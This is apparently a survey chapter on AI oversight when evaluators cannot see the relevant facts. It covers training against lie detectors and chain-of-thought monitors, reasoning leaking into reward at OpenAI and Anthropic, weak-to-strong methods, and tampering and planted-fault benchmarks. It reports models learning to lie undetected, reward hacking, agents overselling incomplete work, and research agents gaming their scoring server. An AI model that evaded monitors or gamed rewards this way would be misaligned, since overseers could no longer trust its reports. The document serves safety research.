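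*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) explores using internal signals of truthfulness as a training reward. It notes that earlier work used these signals to detect false claims after generation or to steer a model as it wrote. Cundy and Gleave also cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear) by adding a probe's penalty to the score used to choose among several candidate answers. Choosing among candidates doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model can't learn which answers the probe misses.

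### The dispute over training against monitors

Critics of letting feedback use a model's reasoning and internal states argue that it destroys the evidence developers most need. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours aligned thoughts and partly favours unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability methods "The Most Forbidden Technique". He argued that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on any technique for analysing that method.

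*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* contrasts these arguments with a defence of training on internal states by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Nanda points out that all training applies pressure to some proxy for good behaviour, and sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid it on internal states. Some aims may also be easier to specify using internal states. For example, a developer might want to reward an agent for fixing a bug because the user asked, rather than because it suspected a test, but the fix can be identical in both cases. Nanda considers it an empirical question whether such training works.

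John Wentworth agrees that outputs and internals are alike in this respect but draws the opposite conclusion. He objects to reinforcement learning from human feedback too, because punishing visible misbehaviour also rewards bad behaviour that looks good. On his view, the problem arises even without a probe. Experiments by Wen and colleagues fit his argument, since evaluators approved more wrong answers after the model was trained.

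The post itself favours using some, perhaps many, proxies in training. It argues that current models are helpful, honest and harmless in most contexts even though imperfect judges guided their training, and that starting from such models makes hidden misalignment less likely. It notes exceptions, including reward hacking and agents that oversell incomplete work. These exceptions weaken the argument more than the post acknowledges, because they are what we would expect if training had removed only the faults that judges notice.

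The lie-detector results support part of each position. Training against a weak detector produced models that lied and escaped detection, as the critics predicted, but a strong detector combined with a strong tie to an honest model produced mostly honest answers. In practice, the disagreement is over whether developers can know that their detector is strong enough. Cundy and Gleave could measure their detector's detection rate because they knew which answers were lies. Where the facts are latent, developers can only estimate that rate from cases they understand, so the critics' warning has more force.

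Using a detector to accept or reject a finished model puts much less pressure on the detector than training against it does. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites Matt MacDermott's argument that validating against a misalignment detector is very different from training against one. Suppose half of all training runs produce a deceptive model, and the detector flags 90% of deceptive models and 10% of honest ones. If the developers discard every flagged model, 10% of the models that pass are deceptive. If they repeat independent runs until one model passes, the chance that it is deceptive is still 10%, because earlier rejections don't affect later runs.

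The calculation is less reassuring if honest models are rare. If 90% of runs produce a deceptive model, half the models that pass are deceptive. The figures also depend on the developers not adjusting their methods after each failure. If they keep changing the training data until a model passes, they are searching for methods that produce models the detector passes, which is a slow way of training against it.

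### Choosing which readings to reserve

A reading of the model's reasoning or internal states is a reasonable candidate for training if developers can check it against known facts and easily replace it when it stops working. A probe for false factual claims meets both conditions. Written reasoning is harder to replace, and it can reveal a plan nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe detects only what it was built to detect. That is a good reason to reserve written reasoning for checking the model rather than training it, although its value depends on the model continuing to write candidly.

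Developers also need a reserve detector for internal states, which should make different mistakes from the detector they use in training. Suppose each detector catches 90% of lies before training, but the reserve catches only 20% of the lies that the training detector misses. If training then teaches the model to tell only lies that the training detector misses, the reserve will catch about 20% of them. Two probes that read the same layer and learned from the same labels are likely to miss many of the same lies. Developers can check for this in advance by testing the reserve on lies that the training detector missed.

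OpenAI monitors its models' internal states at scale. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's activations at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The system adds an estimated 20% to the compute needed to run the models it monitors. It covers reinforcement learning as well as deployment, so the developers have to keep its alarms out of the reward.

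### Noticing a leak into training

Developers can accidentally let the reward depend on a signal they meant to keep out of it. Redwood Research reports that graders had access to the reasoning in some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI discovered this by running a new automated detection system on past training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function for Claude Mythos, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed it. An earlier error had exposed a smaller number of chains of thought for Opus 4.6.

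Finding a leak is easier than showing it did no harm. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that monitorability was unaffected. Redwood's reviewer thought this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the discovery had caused.

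The remaining concern is that the training could suppress rare signs of misalignment without changing the model's overall monitorability score. In Redwood's example, a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scores, and the grader penalizes only those attempts. That grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, so the penalty would apply to 15 attempts in every million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The training runs are so large that even this fraction may amount to more reinforcement learning than most experiments on the subject use. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the leak had suppressed such signs of misalignment.

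Other leaks bypass automated graders. An engineer may read the reasoning before scoring the code, or a team may delete training examples that the reserved monitor flagged. Redwood adds that a new model can inherit unmonitorable reasoning if developers train it on an older model's outputs. To catch these leaks, developers need a record of everything each grader, reviewer and data filter received. They can also score the same outputs with and without the reasoning attached. The reasoning is affecting the reward if attaching it changes the scores more than switching between two versions of the grader that never see it.

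Developers should also repeat a fixed set of monitorability tests over time. OpenAI has released datasets and reference code for many of its tests and added results for older models, back to o1 and o3, which give later models a baseline. A fall in the score shows that the reading reserved for monitoring has become less useful, though it doesn't identify the cause.

A fall in flags is harder to interpret, because it can mean better behaviour or less revealing reasoning. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose an older model misbehaves 100 times and a monitor catches 80% of the cases, raising 80 flags. If a newer model gets 40 flags, it may have misbehaved 50 times with the same detection rate, or 100 times with a detection rate of 40%. To tell which, developers need cases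 where they know from other evidence that the model misbehaved, so that they can measure how many the monitor still catches.

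## Training when the variable stays latent

Some facts stay latent no matter which instruments, critics and probes developers add. For example, if nobody knows how to find a certain flaw in code, reviewers can't label it, so the system's behaviour on code with that flaw depends on what it learned from other code. Because of the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues, each method for these cases relies on a further assumption, such as one about what the model already knows or how the evaluator goes wrong.

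### Weak supervisors and strong students

An evaluator who makes many mistakes may still give a capable model enough information to work out the intended task. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using a small language model in place of the human evaluator. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, and trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels for comparison. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

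PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, PGR is 0.5.

The students consistently did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% when training also encouraged confident predictions. Results were much poorer for reward modelling, the task closest to ordinary feedback training, in which the student learns which chatbot answers people prefer.

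The method assumes that the student already represents the intended task and that this task is easier to fit than the supervisor's mistakes. As *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* notes, Burns and colleagues found some support for this. Students did better if they first had unsupervised training related to the task, which should make the relevant concepts easier to learn from noisy labels.

Human supervisors may be harder to outperform than the small models that acted as supervisors in the experiment. Burns and colleagues expect future models to represent human behaviour well, which would make human mistakes easier to imitate, whereas their large models may not have learned anything that helped them imitate a small model's mistakes. The large models' pretraining data also included many human answers to similar tasks, and nobody can supply such answers for tasks beyond human ability.

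Later work has tried to remove the supervisor's mistakes before the student sees them. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate whether each of the supervisor's labels was correct, based on the supervisor's activations. They trained this network on questions with known answers, used it to score the supervisor's labels on a different set of questions in the same format, and trained the student only on the highest-scoring labels.

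The table shows their results for a 7-billion-parameter student on general-knowledge questions. The 1-billion-parameter supervisor answered 43.1% correctly. Training on correct labels raised the student's accuracy above its untrained level, and the last column gives the share of that gain each method recovered.

| Labels used to train the student | Accuracy | PGR | Improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
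| None | 65.1% | 0.72 | 0% |
| Supervisor's labels, chosen at random | 69.3% | 0.85 | 48% |
| Supervisor's labels, chosen by trust score | 73.7% | 0.997 | 99% |
| Correct labels | 73.8% | 1 | 100% |

In the PGR column, calculated here from the accuracies, an untrained student gets 0.72 because it was already much better than its supervisor. A high PGR is therefore weak evidence that the supervision had any effect, unless the researchers also report how the student performs without it.

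On these questions, trust filtering matched correct labels, within the margin of error, in five of eight combinations of supervisor and student, and did significantly better in one. In mathematics, it recovered 91% and 92.5% of the improvement for two students whose supervisor solved fewer than 5% of the test problems. But randomly chosen labels recovered 84% and 73% for the same students, so the filter explains only part of that success.

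The filter performed worse when the researchers moved it between different kinds of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also requires known answers and, like a probe, may learn which labels a specialist would accept rather than which are correct.

More weak labels don't always help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives conditions under which a student improves only if the number of weak labels falls within a bounded range. Under other conditions, more labels help if the student is large enough. The paper also cites Busbridge and colleagues (2025), who found that too many labels eventually removed the student's advantage in trained language models. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns against training the student too long and says the supervisor's confidence needs to match its accuracy.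 Limiting both labels and training time would make sense if a student first learns the broad task and only later the supervisor's particular mistakes. Developers would then want to stop before the student becomes a good evaluation simulator, but they need some cases where the correct answer is known to tell when that is.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) shows how much those known cases can contribute to a good result. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a pair of small open-weight models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, tasks the agents hadn't worked on. It gave no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training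 system.

The agents could send each idea to a server that returned its PGR. Calculating PGR requires correct answers, so a developer facing a latent variable would have no such server. Some agents also exploited the setup. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and had the strong model choose it, ignoring the supervisor. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the answer. Anthropic disqualified these entries, which it could recognise only by inspecting the methods as well as the scores.

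### From easy cases to hard ones

Evaluators who misjudge hard cases may judge easy ones almost perfectly. Developers can therefore train on the easy cases alone and hope that what the system learns carries over to the hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) describe conflicting early results in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that training on easy questions often prepared models for hard ones about as well as training on hard questions did. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that reward models could generalize from easy cases to hard ones, but that models trained to produce answers might not.

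Kordi and colleagues suspected that human judgements of difficulty were one source of the confusion. They estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model with θ = 1 answers a question with β = 0 correctly 73% of the time, and one with β = 3 only 12% of the time. The researchers sorted each set into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group and tested them on the others. What the models learned carried over best to neighbouring groups. As the difference in difficulty grew, the benefit shrank, and training sometimes left a model worse than it had been before.

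Most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little relation to difficulty for the models. Developers can label only the cases that people find easy to judge, so the labelled cases may not be easy for the model, and the unlabelled ones may not be hard for it. If the model can already detect a flaw in an unlabelled case, it may need only a little training to report it. But the experiment tested questions that are hard for models, so it doesn't show how well training carries over to questions that are hard only for people.

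*Unsupervised elicitation* uses no labels. Burns and colleagues introduced one such method in 2022. It pairs each statement with its negation and searches for a direction in the model's activations along which the two get confident, opposite values. Truth has this property, since a statement and its negation can't both be true. But "an engineer would believe this" often has it too, so the method can find the engineer's opinion instead.

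In an experiment reported in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to choose the better poem. Their method did no better than chance, as they expected. Such methods find concepts that are already prominent in the model, and the data contained no information about the researchers' preference for poems that mention the sun.

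A training method may also pick up a more prominent feature instead of the latent fact. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use labels for easy examples and methods that use no labels. In one test, they paired right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems and added an irrelevant feature, such as a remark that somebody agreed with the solution, to one solution in each pair at random. Performance fell most when the added feature was most prominent. On a set of political statements, most methods picked out the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt was about factual accuracy.

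The researchers also varied the share of good training examples. In one dataset, 50%, 99% or 100% of the command sequences were safe and the rest were malicious. A real collection of code is likely to resemble the 99% case, but some unsupervised methods are designed for roughly equal numbers of true and false statements. A third test mixed mathematics with political value judgements, and a good method should be uncertain about the value judgements. No method was reliable on any of the three challenges, and combining methods only partly helped.

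### Describing the evaluator to the model

Developers often know something about how their evaluators go wrong. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* uses this knowledge by adding a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. A model might learn from some examples marked "the reviewer skims" and others marked "the reviewer reads carefully". After training, the developers describe an ideal reviewer and hope the model extends the pattern to it, even though no such reviewer appeared in training.

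In the first experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political articles written from four points of view, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each prompt named the article's point of view. At test time, the prompts gave the point of view as "UNBIASED", a label the model had not seen in training. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded how evenly each model treated pairs of requests from opposite sides.

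| Training | Even-handed answers |
|---|---|
| Biased articles without labels | 49.8% |
| Biased articles with shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Biased articles with correct labels | 64.8% |
| No additional training | 82.0% |

The shuffled labels show that extra text in the prompt was not enough. But correct labels prevented only a little under half of the damage that the biased articles did. The original model still did better than any of the trained ones, and it refused more often. The grader may also favour the style of the closely related Claude model that wrote the training articles.

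The second experiment used reinforcement learning. A user proposes an answer to a simple addition problem, and the model says whether it is correct. If the user is wrong, the model earns a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s measures how suggestible the evaluator is. The researchers varied s between 0.5 and 1.5 in training. If the values are spread evenly, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as correcting it, so a model that can't see s has no reason to prefer the truth. A model that sees s can learn to correct the user when s is below 1 and agree when s is above 1.

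When the researchers then described an evaluator with no suggestibility, the model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels, and its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5%. These are averages, and results varied widely between runs. The model learned to follow the labels well in six of the nine training runs and stayed sycophantic in the other three.

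This success depended on evaluators with s below 1, for whom the reward favoured correct answers. The model only had to extend that pattern from its training data. When no reviewer can detect a flaw, the reward is the same under every description of the evaluator, so the data contain no such pattern. The method then relies on the model's own understanding of what an ideal reviewer would notice. Developers also have to describe their evaluators accurately, which is hard when nobody knows about the blind spot.

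### Modelling what the evaluator believed

When a reviewer approves a program with a hidden flaw, the approval is evidence that the reviewer likes sound programs and believed this was one. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) work out when developers can use such evidence to recover what the reviewer wants. They model the reviewer's beliefs about *features*, such as whether code is simple or contains a vulnerability, whereas Lang and colleagues had modelled beliefs about complete histories.

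Let λᵢ(ξ) be the extent to which feature i is actually present in a history ξ, and εᵢ(o) the extent to which the evaluator believes it is present after observing o. If Rᵢ is how much the evaluator values the feature, the true return and the feedback are

G(ξ) = Σ λᵢ(ξ) Rᵢ and F(o) = Σ εᵢ(o) Rᵢ.

Suppose a reviewer gives valid code 4 points and deducts 10 for a vulnerability. Programs A and B are both valid and have the same vulnerability. The reviewer notices it in A, which scores −6, but misses it in B, which scores 4. Developers who know what the reviewer believed about each program can work out the 4 points and the 10-point deduction from these scores. They can then give B its proper score of −6.

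If the reviewer had missed the vulnerability in A too, the feedback would contain no information about how they value vulnerabilities. A reward function that gives 10 points for each one would fit every score just as well. The formal condition that rules out this ambiguity is *completeness*, which means that the belief model and the feedback together determine every true return. This holds if the features of every possible history are a weighted sum of the features that the evaluator believed were present in the observations. The evaluator can misjudge many programs, as long as their beliefs vary enough for us to infer how they value each feature.

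Prior knowledge can make up for missing observations. In one of the paper's examples, developers want to write stories for a child called Alice, who cares about four features of a story. The developers can work out all four preferences from her scores for four stories with suitably different features. They need only three stories if they already know that her liking for scary stories is exactly the opposite of her liking for moral lessons.

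The difficult part is knowing λ and ε. To correct the score of program B, a person or a system has to detect B's vulnerability. A developer can use the method to work out how much the reviewer would mind the flaw, but not to find it.

Lang and Forré therefore ask whether a rougher belief model would suffice. One belief model *covers* another if it can reproduce every combination of true return and feedback that the other allows. If a model covers the evaluator's true belief model and is complete, fitting it to the feedback recovers the true return function. A model with more features covers more possibilities but is harder to make complete, because there are more values to determine.

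The paper suggests building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model. Developers would fit a reward to the AI's representation of what the evaluator believed, then apply that reward to its representation of what actually happened. This works if a linear map translates the AI's features into the evaluator's, for both facts and beliefs. Research on *sparse autoencoders*, which use linear maps to find interpretable concepts in a model's activations, gives some reason to expect that such a map exists. The proposal is preliminary and purely theoretical. As with probes, developers would still have to check that the representation of "what happened" tracks the vulnerability itself.

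### Confining what the model learns to part of the network

In ordinary training, every example can change all of a network's parameters. With *gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, developers choose which parameters each example can change. They can use the few cases they understand to assign different kinds of behaviour to different parts of the network, then switch off a part after training.

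Lang and Forré describe the problem in one of their experiments. An agent could reach a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad. In a comparison run without routing, the simulated overseer didn't know which one the agent had reached, and the agent learned to approach the ghost.

Routing addresses this by giving the network one part for diamonds and another for ghosts. When the overseer knows which one the agent reached, training changes only the matching part. When the overseer doesn't know, training can change both. Developers hope that once the ghost part has begun to produce ghost-seeking, most of what the agent learns from unlabelled ghost episodes will also go into that part, because a small change there is enough to fit those episodes well. After training, developers switch off the ghost part and keep the rest.

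This approach assumes that unlabelled cases use the same parts of the network as the labelled ones. Training on planted security flaws might teach one part of a coding model to write that kind of flaw, but the ability to write an unlabelled kind could develop anywhere in the network. The wanted and unwanted behaviour must also be separable. If the model uses the same skills to write secure code and to hide a vulnerability, switching off part of the network may remove both abilities or neither.

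### Agreement among imperfect judges

Proper scoring rules need the true outcome, but *peer prediction* uses another judge's report instead. If two judges each have some information about a program, one judge's honest verdict helps predict the other's.

Suppose half of all programs are flawed, and each judge is right 90% of the time with independent errors. Two honest judges then agree on 82% of programs. Rewarding agreement alone would be a mistake, because the judges could agree every time by always saying "sound". One solution is to reward them for how often they agree on the same program, minus how often one judge's verdict matches the other's verdict on an unrelated program. Honest judges then receive 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32 on average, while judges who always say "sound" receive 1 − 1 = 0.

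Agreement can also reveal how accurate the judges are. If a and b are the accuracies of two judges, then, with both kinds of program equally common and errors equally likely in both directions,

2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

With three judges, the rates at which each pair agrees give three equations for the three unknown accuracies, whereas two judges give only one equation for two unknowns. If each pair agrees 82% of the time, the judges must all be right 90% of the time or all be right 10% of the time. To choose between these solutions, the developers only have to assume that the judges are better than chance.

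The calculation assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Suppose 20% of programs look the opposite of what they are, with sound and flawed programs affected equally often, and each judge independently reports how a program looks, correctly 90% of the time. Each pair still agrees 82% of the time, so the calculation still gives an accuracy of 90%, but the judges are now right on only 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of programs. Their verdicts follow the same pattern as before, so no statistical test on the verdicts alone can distinguish the two situations.

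Peer prediction then rewards the wrong behaviour. If a system knows the truth about every program and reports it, it agrees with a judge 74% of the time and earns a reward of 0.24. If it instead reports how the programs look, it agrees 90% of the time and earns 0.40, so training would favour an evaluation simulator.

In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) weaken the independence assumption for social scientists who use language models to label texts. Their method needs at least three sets of labels. Errors may share a cause, such as a text that is hard for every model to label, as long as the analysis accounts for measured features of the text. They suggest using models from different families with varied prompts, and show how to test the assumption with a fourth set of labels. The method performed well in a validation study where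 independence held only approximately.

They aim to correct statistical results, such as the estimated effect of an advertisement's tone, not to identify which individual labels are wrong. In training, the same calculation could show developers that their judges are unreliable on one type of code, but it would not supply the missing labels. Features of the text also can't account for an error that depends on something nobody has measured.

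### Separating facts from claims

People write many false things, and a model trained to imitate them learns to do the same. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) proposes marking in the training data the difference between what people write and what is true. His research programme, *Scientist AI*, aims to build a system that predicts how likely statements are to be true but has no goals of its own. He founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop it.

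A program rewrites the training data so that a proven theorem appears as "X is true", while a social media post or a claim in a scientific paper appears as "someone wrote X". After training, developers ask questions in the first form to get the system's own estimate, and in the second to find out what a person would say. They don't need labelled examples of each latent variable, because ordinary language already describes it and language models can extend what they learn to new sentences.

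The system answers "true", "false" or "unknown". Bengio argues that, with enough data and computing power, its confident answers will be correct, though it may answer "unknown" when it knows the answer. This is why he doesn't claim to have solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. He thinks such a system is enough for safety, because developers can refuse any action that it isn't confident is safe. For uncertain events, they can ask whether the probability of harm lies between, say, 0.90 and 0.95, which has a definite answer.

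Whether the promise holds depends on how the system extends the word "true" beyond the verified facts. Bengio considers a system that says "true" only when people could prove the claim, and its only drawback is some unnecessary "unknown" answers. But the system might instead learn, like an evaluation simulator, to say "true" whenever competent people would be certain. Engineers are sometimes certain that a flawed program is secure, and this system would confidently agree with them. To discourage this, the training data would need verified cases in which confident people were wrong.

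Bengio acknowledges that verified facts will make up a small share of the data. He proposes having the system explain why somebody wrote X, with "X is true" as one possible cause, so that ordinary text also trains it to judge whether X is true. He also can't rule out that the meanings of statements drift during training, so that "the code is secure" comes to represent something else inside the system. He suggests testing whether its statements keep the meanings they have in a normal language model.

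Bengio also argues that such a system is unlikely to acquire goals by accident. A random Go player with a 1% chance of finding a good move would need to find about 100 in a row, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. Predictors that skilfully bias their answers to achieve some aim should be similarly rare among all possible predictors. But accurate predictors are also extremely rare, and training finds them anyway. The rarity of biased predictors is therefore reassuring only if nothing in training favours them, which is why Bengio wants to prevent the system from interacting with the world while it learns. The talk gives arguments for these ideas but reports no experiments.

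### Signs that an assumption has failed

To detect most of the signs in the table, developers need a few cases where they know the truth, even if those cases don't cover everything the system will encounter.

| Method | Assumption | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training | The intended task is easier to learn than the supervisor's mistakes | On known cases, the student repeats more of those mistakes as training continues |
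| Filtering weak labels | Signs of a correct label carry over from known questions to new ones | Spot checks find many errors among the most trusted labels |
| Easy-to-hard training | Easy and hard cases call on the same ability | Accuracy falls with each step in difficulty, or drops below that of the untrained model |
| Unsupervised elicitation | Truth is the most prominent feature that fits | Verdicts change when somebody adds an irrelevant feature, such as another person's agreement |
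| Describing the evaluator | The model extends a described pattern to a better evaluator | Changing the description barely changes the answers, or shuffled descriptions work as well |
| Modelling beliefs | Developers know what evaluators believed, and those beliefs reveal every value that matters | The model predicts evaluators' scores badly, or two conflicting sets of values fit them equally well |
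| Gradient routing | Unlabelled bad behaviour develops in the same part of the network as labelled bad behaviour | The behaviour continues after developers switch that part off |
| Agreement among judges | Judges err independently, given what the developers have measured | Judges are unanimous and wrong on known cases more often than independent errors would allow |
| Separating facts from claims | "True" keeps its meaning where people are confidently wrong | The system confidently repeats a common error that the developers know about |

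## Testing whether feedback tracks the latent variable

To test a feedback rule, experimenters need cases where they know the latent fact and the evaluator doesn't. They collect the usual feedback on those cases, keep the fact out of training, and then compare the feedback with the fact. For the coding agent, a reviewer might plant a security flaw in 100 of 200 programs, put all 200 through the ordinary tests and the fifteen-minute inspection, and count the rewards. If 95 sound programs and 40 flawed ones earn a reward, the feedback depends on the flaws, but an agent that writes flawed code would still be rewarded 40% of the time.

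The reviewer should repeat the comparison on outputs from the trained system. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved far more wrong answers after the model was trained than before, so testing only the starting model would have made the feedback look much safer than it was.

### Benchmarks for measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets built on this design. One turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it, and a "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code. Three measurements follow: the greatest shine of any item in the vault, the greatest hardness of any item, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one program the robber takes the diamond, but the protector has already added an equally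 hard rock and rewritten the code behind the other two measurements. All three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone, which makes this a *fake positive*. In a *real positive*, all three are positive and the diamond is still there.

The training data include 5,000 *trusted* programs, made from simple actions that never produce a fake positive, and 20,000 *untrusted* ones that also use more complicated actions. Of the untrusted programs, 10% are fake positives and 40% are real positives. If developers rewarded every program with three positive readings, one reward in five on the untrusted programs would be wrong. The task is to train a detector that distinguishes real from fake positives without data on where the diamond is in the untrusted programs. The researchers use those data only for scoring and for training a comparison detector.

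The metric for a detector is its *AUROC*, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen real positive a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The method that did best on most of the collections uses evidence of failed tampering. If the protector fakes the shine but not the hardness, the readings are inconsistent. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish programs with inconsistent readings from trusted programs, hoping it would also recognise tampering that faked all three measurements. The baselines in the table are detectors trained only to predict the measurements.

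| Collection | Fact the experimenters hold back | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is in the list | Shine, hardness, printed contents | Four methods beat the baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really meets its profit target | An auditor's three checks on the money | The tampering probe did best but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a certain condition | Three traits of an edited version | The tampering probe beat the baselines but fell short of a probe trained on the truth |
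| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Five to ten tests | No method beat the simplest baselines |

The last collection is the closest to the coding agent's situation, and the methods failed on it. One of its faulty functions should add two numbers but doubles the first one instead, and it passes because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Nobody attempted tampering, so the data contain no failed attempts for the methods to learn from. Roger and colleagues couldn't tell whether their methods or their data caused the failure, since the model also predicted the test results poorly.

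The facts held back for scoring are sometimes proxies themselves. In the stories, the "truth" is GPT-4's answer to a direct question about the bank account. For most of the functions, the truth comes from solutions GPT-4 wrote, which the researchers estimate are wrong less than 5% of the time. The examples were fixed in advance, so no system was learning to evade the detectors. The lie-detector experiments of Cundy and Gleave suggest that such learning could make a large difference.

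### Models with planted faults

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained the fault into the model itself. They finetuned eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions with two possible answers, which produced 96 "quirky" models. Each model learns to answer correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name is "Bob", such as accepting a sum whose first digit is one too high or classifying a city as in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

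The experimenters know the right answers, so they can check whether a probe finds them in the activations while the model gives Bob's answers. In their main test, they imitated developers who can verify only easy cases by training probes on easy questions with Alice and testing them on hard questions with Bob. The best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts, so it closed about 75% of the gap between those two.

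This is good evidence that a model can represent a correct answer it has learned not to give. But the results varied a lot around the average. The same type of probe recovered 92% of the gap on hemispheres and 40% on science questions. Probes on middle layers tended to track the truth, but those on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to output.

Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector, which learns what the activations look like on Alice's easy questions and flags anything unusual. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. A detector with that AUROC might catch 85% of untruthful answers while wrongly flagging 10% of truthful ones. If only 100 answers in 10,000 are untruthful, it would raise 85 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so whether an AUROC is high enough depends on how common failures are.

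Part of that success may have come from detecting the name, since every normal example said "Alice" and every faulty one said "Bob". In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 32, half for each behaviour, and tested detectors on names that weren't in the training data. Detection became harder on nearly every task. The best method averaged 0.94 on one model and 0.79 on another, and no detector worked across all models and tasks.

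They excluded the models that never learned the planted mistake. On the science questions, over 99% of the easy statements were true and over 99% of the hard ones were false. This accidental correlation could easily mislead a detector or make it look more accurate than it is.

Later experiments use faults that are better hidden. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and recovered the word both by prompting and by reading the activations. This was a small, easy test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, which the models were trained to deny. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses. With ordinary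 chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, in which a second model writes many varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

In AuditBench, the investigator's success depended greatly on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. The advantage largely disappeared for models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger kind. A fault that arises by accident in ordinary training comes from neither combination of training, so no single AuditBench success rate predicts how often an auditor would find one.

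Researchers also need to check that a model with a planted fault actually shows it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 AuditBench models, with criteria fixed beforehand. A model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may not have missed anything.

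### How large the gap is in current practice

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, each with tests that decide whether a solution passes. Three experts reviewed every candidate problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 problems that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the 138.

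Most of these faults cause the tests to reject correct work. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require specific implementation details. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description doesn't specify.

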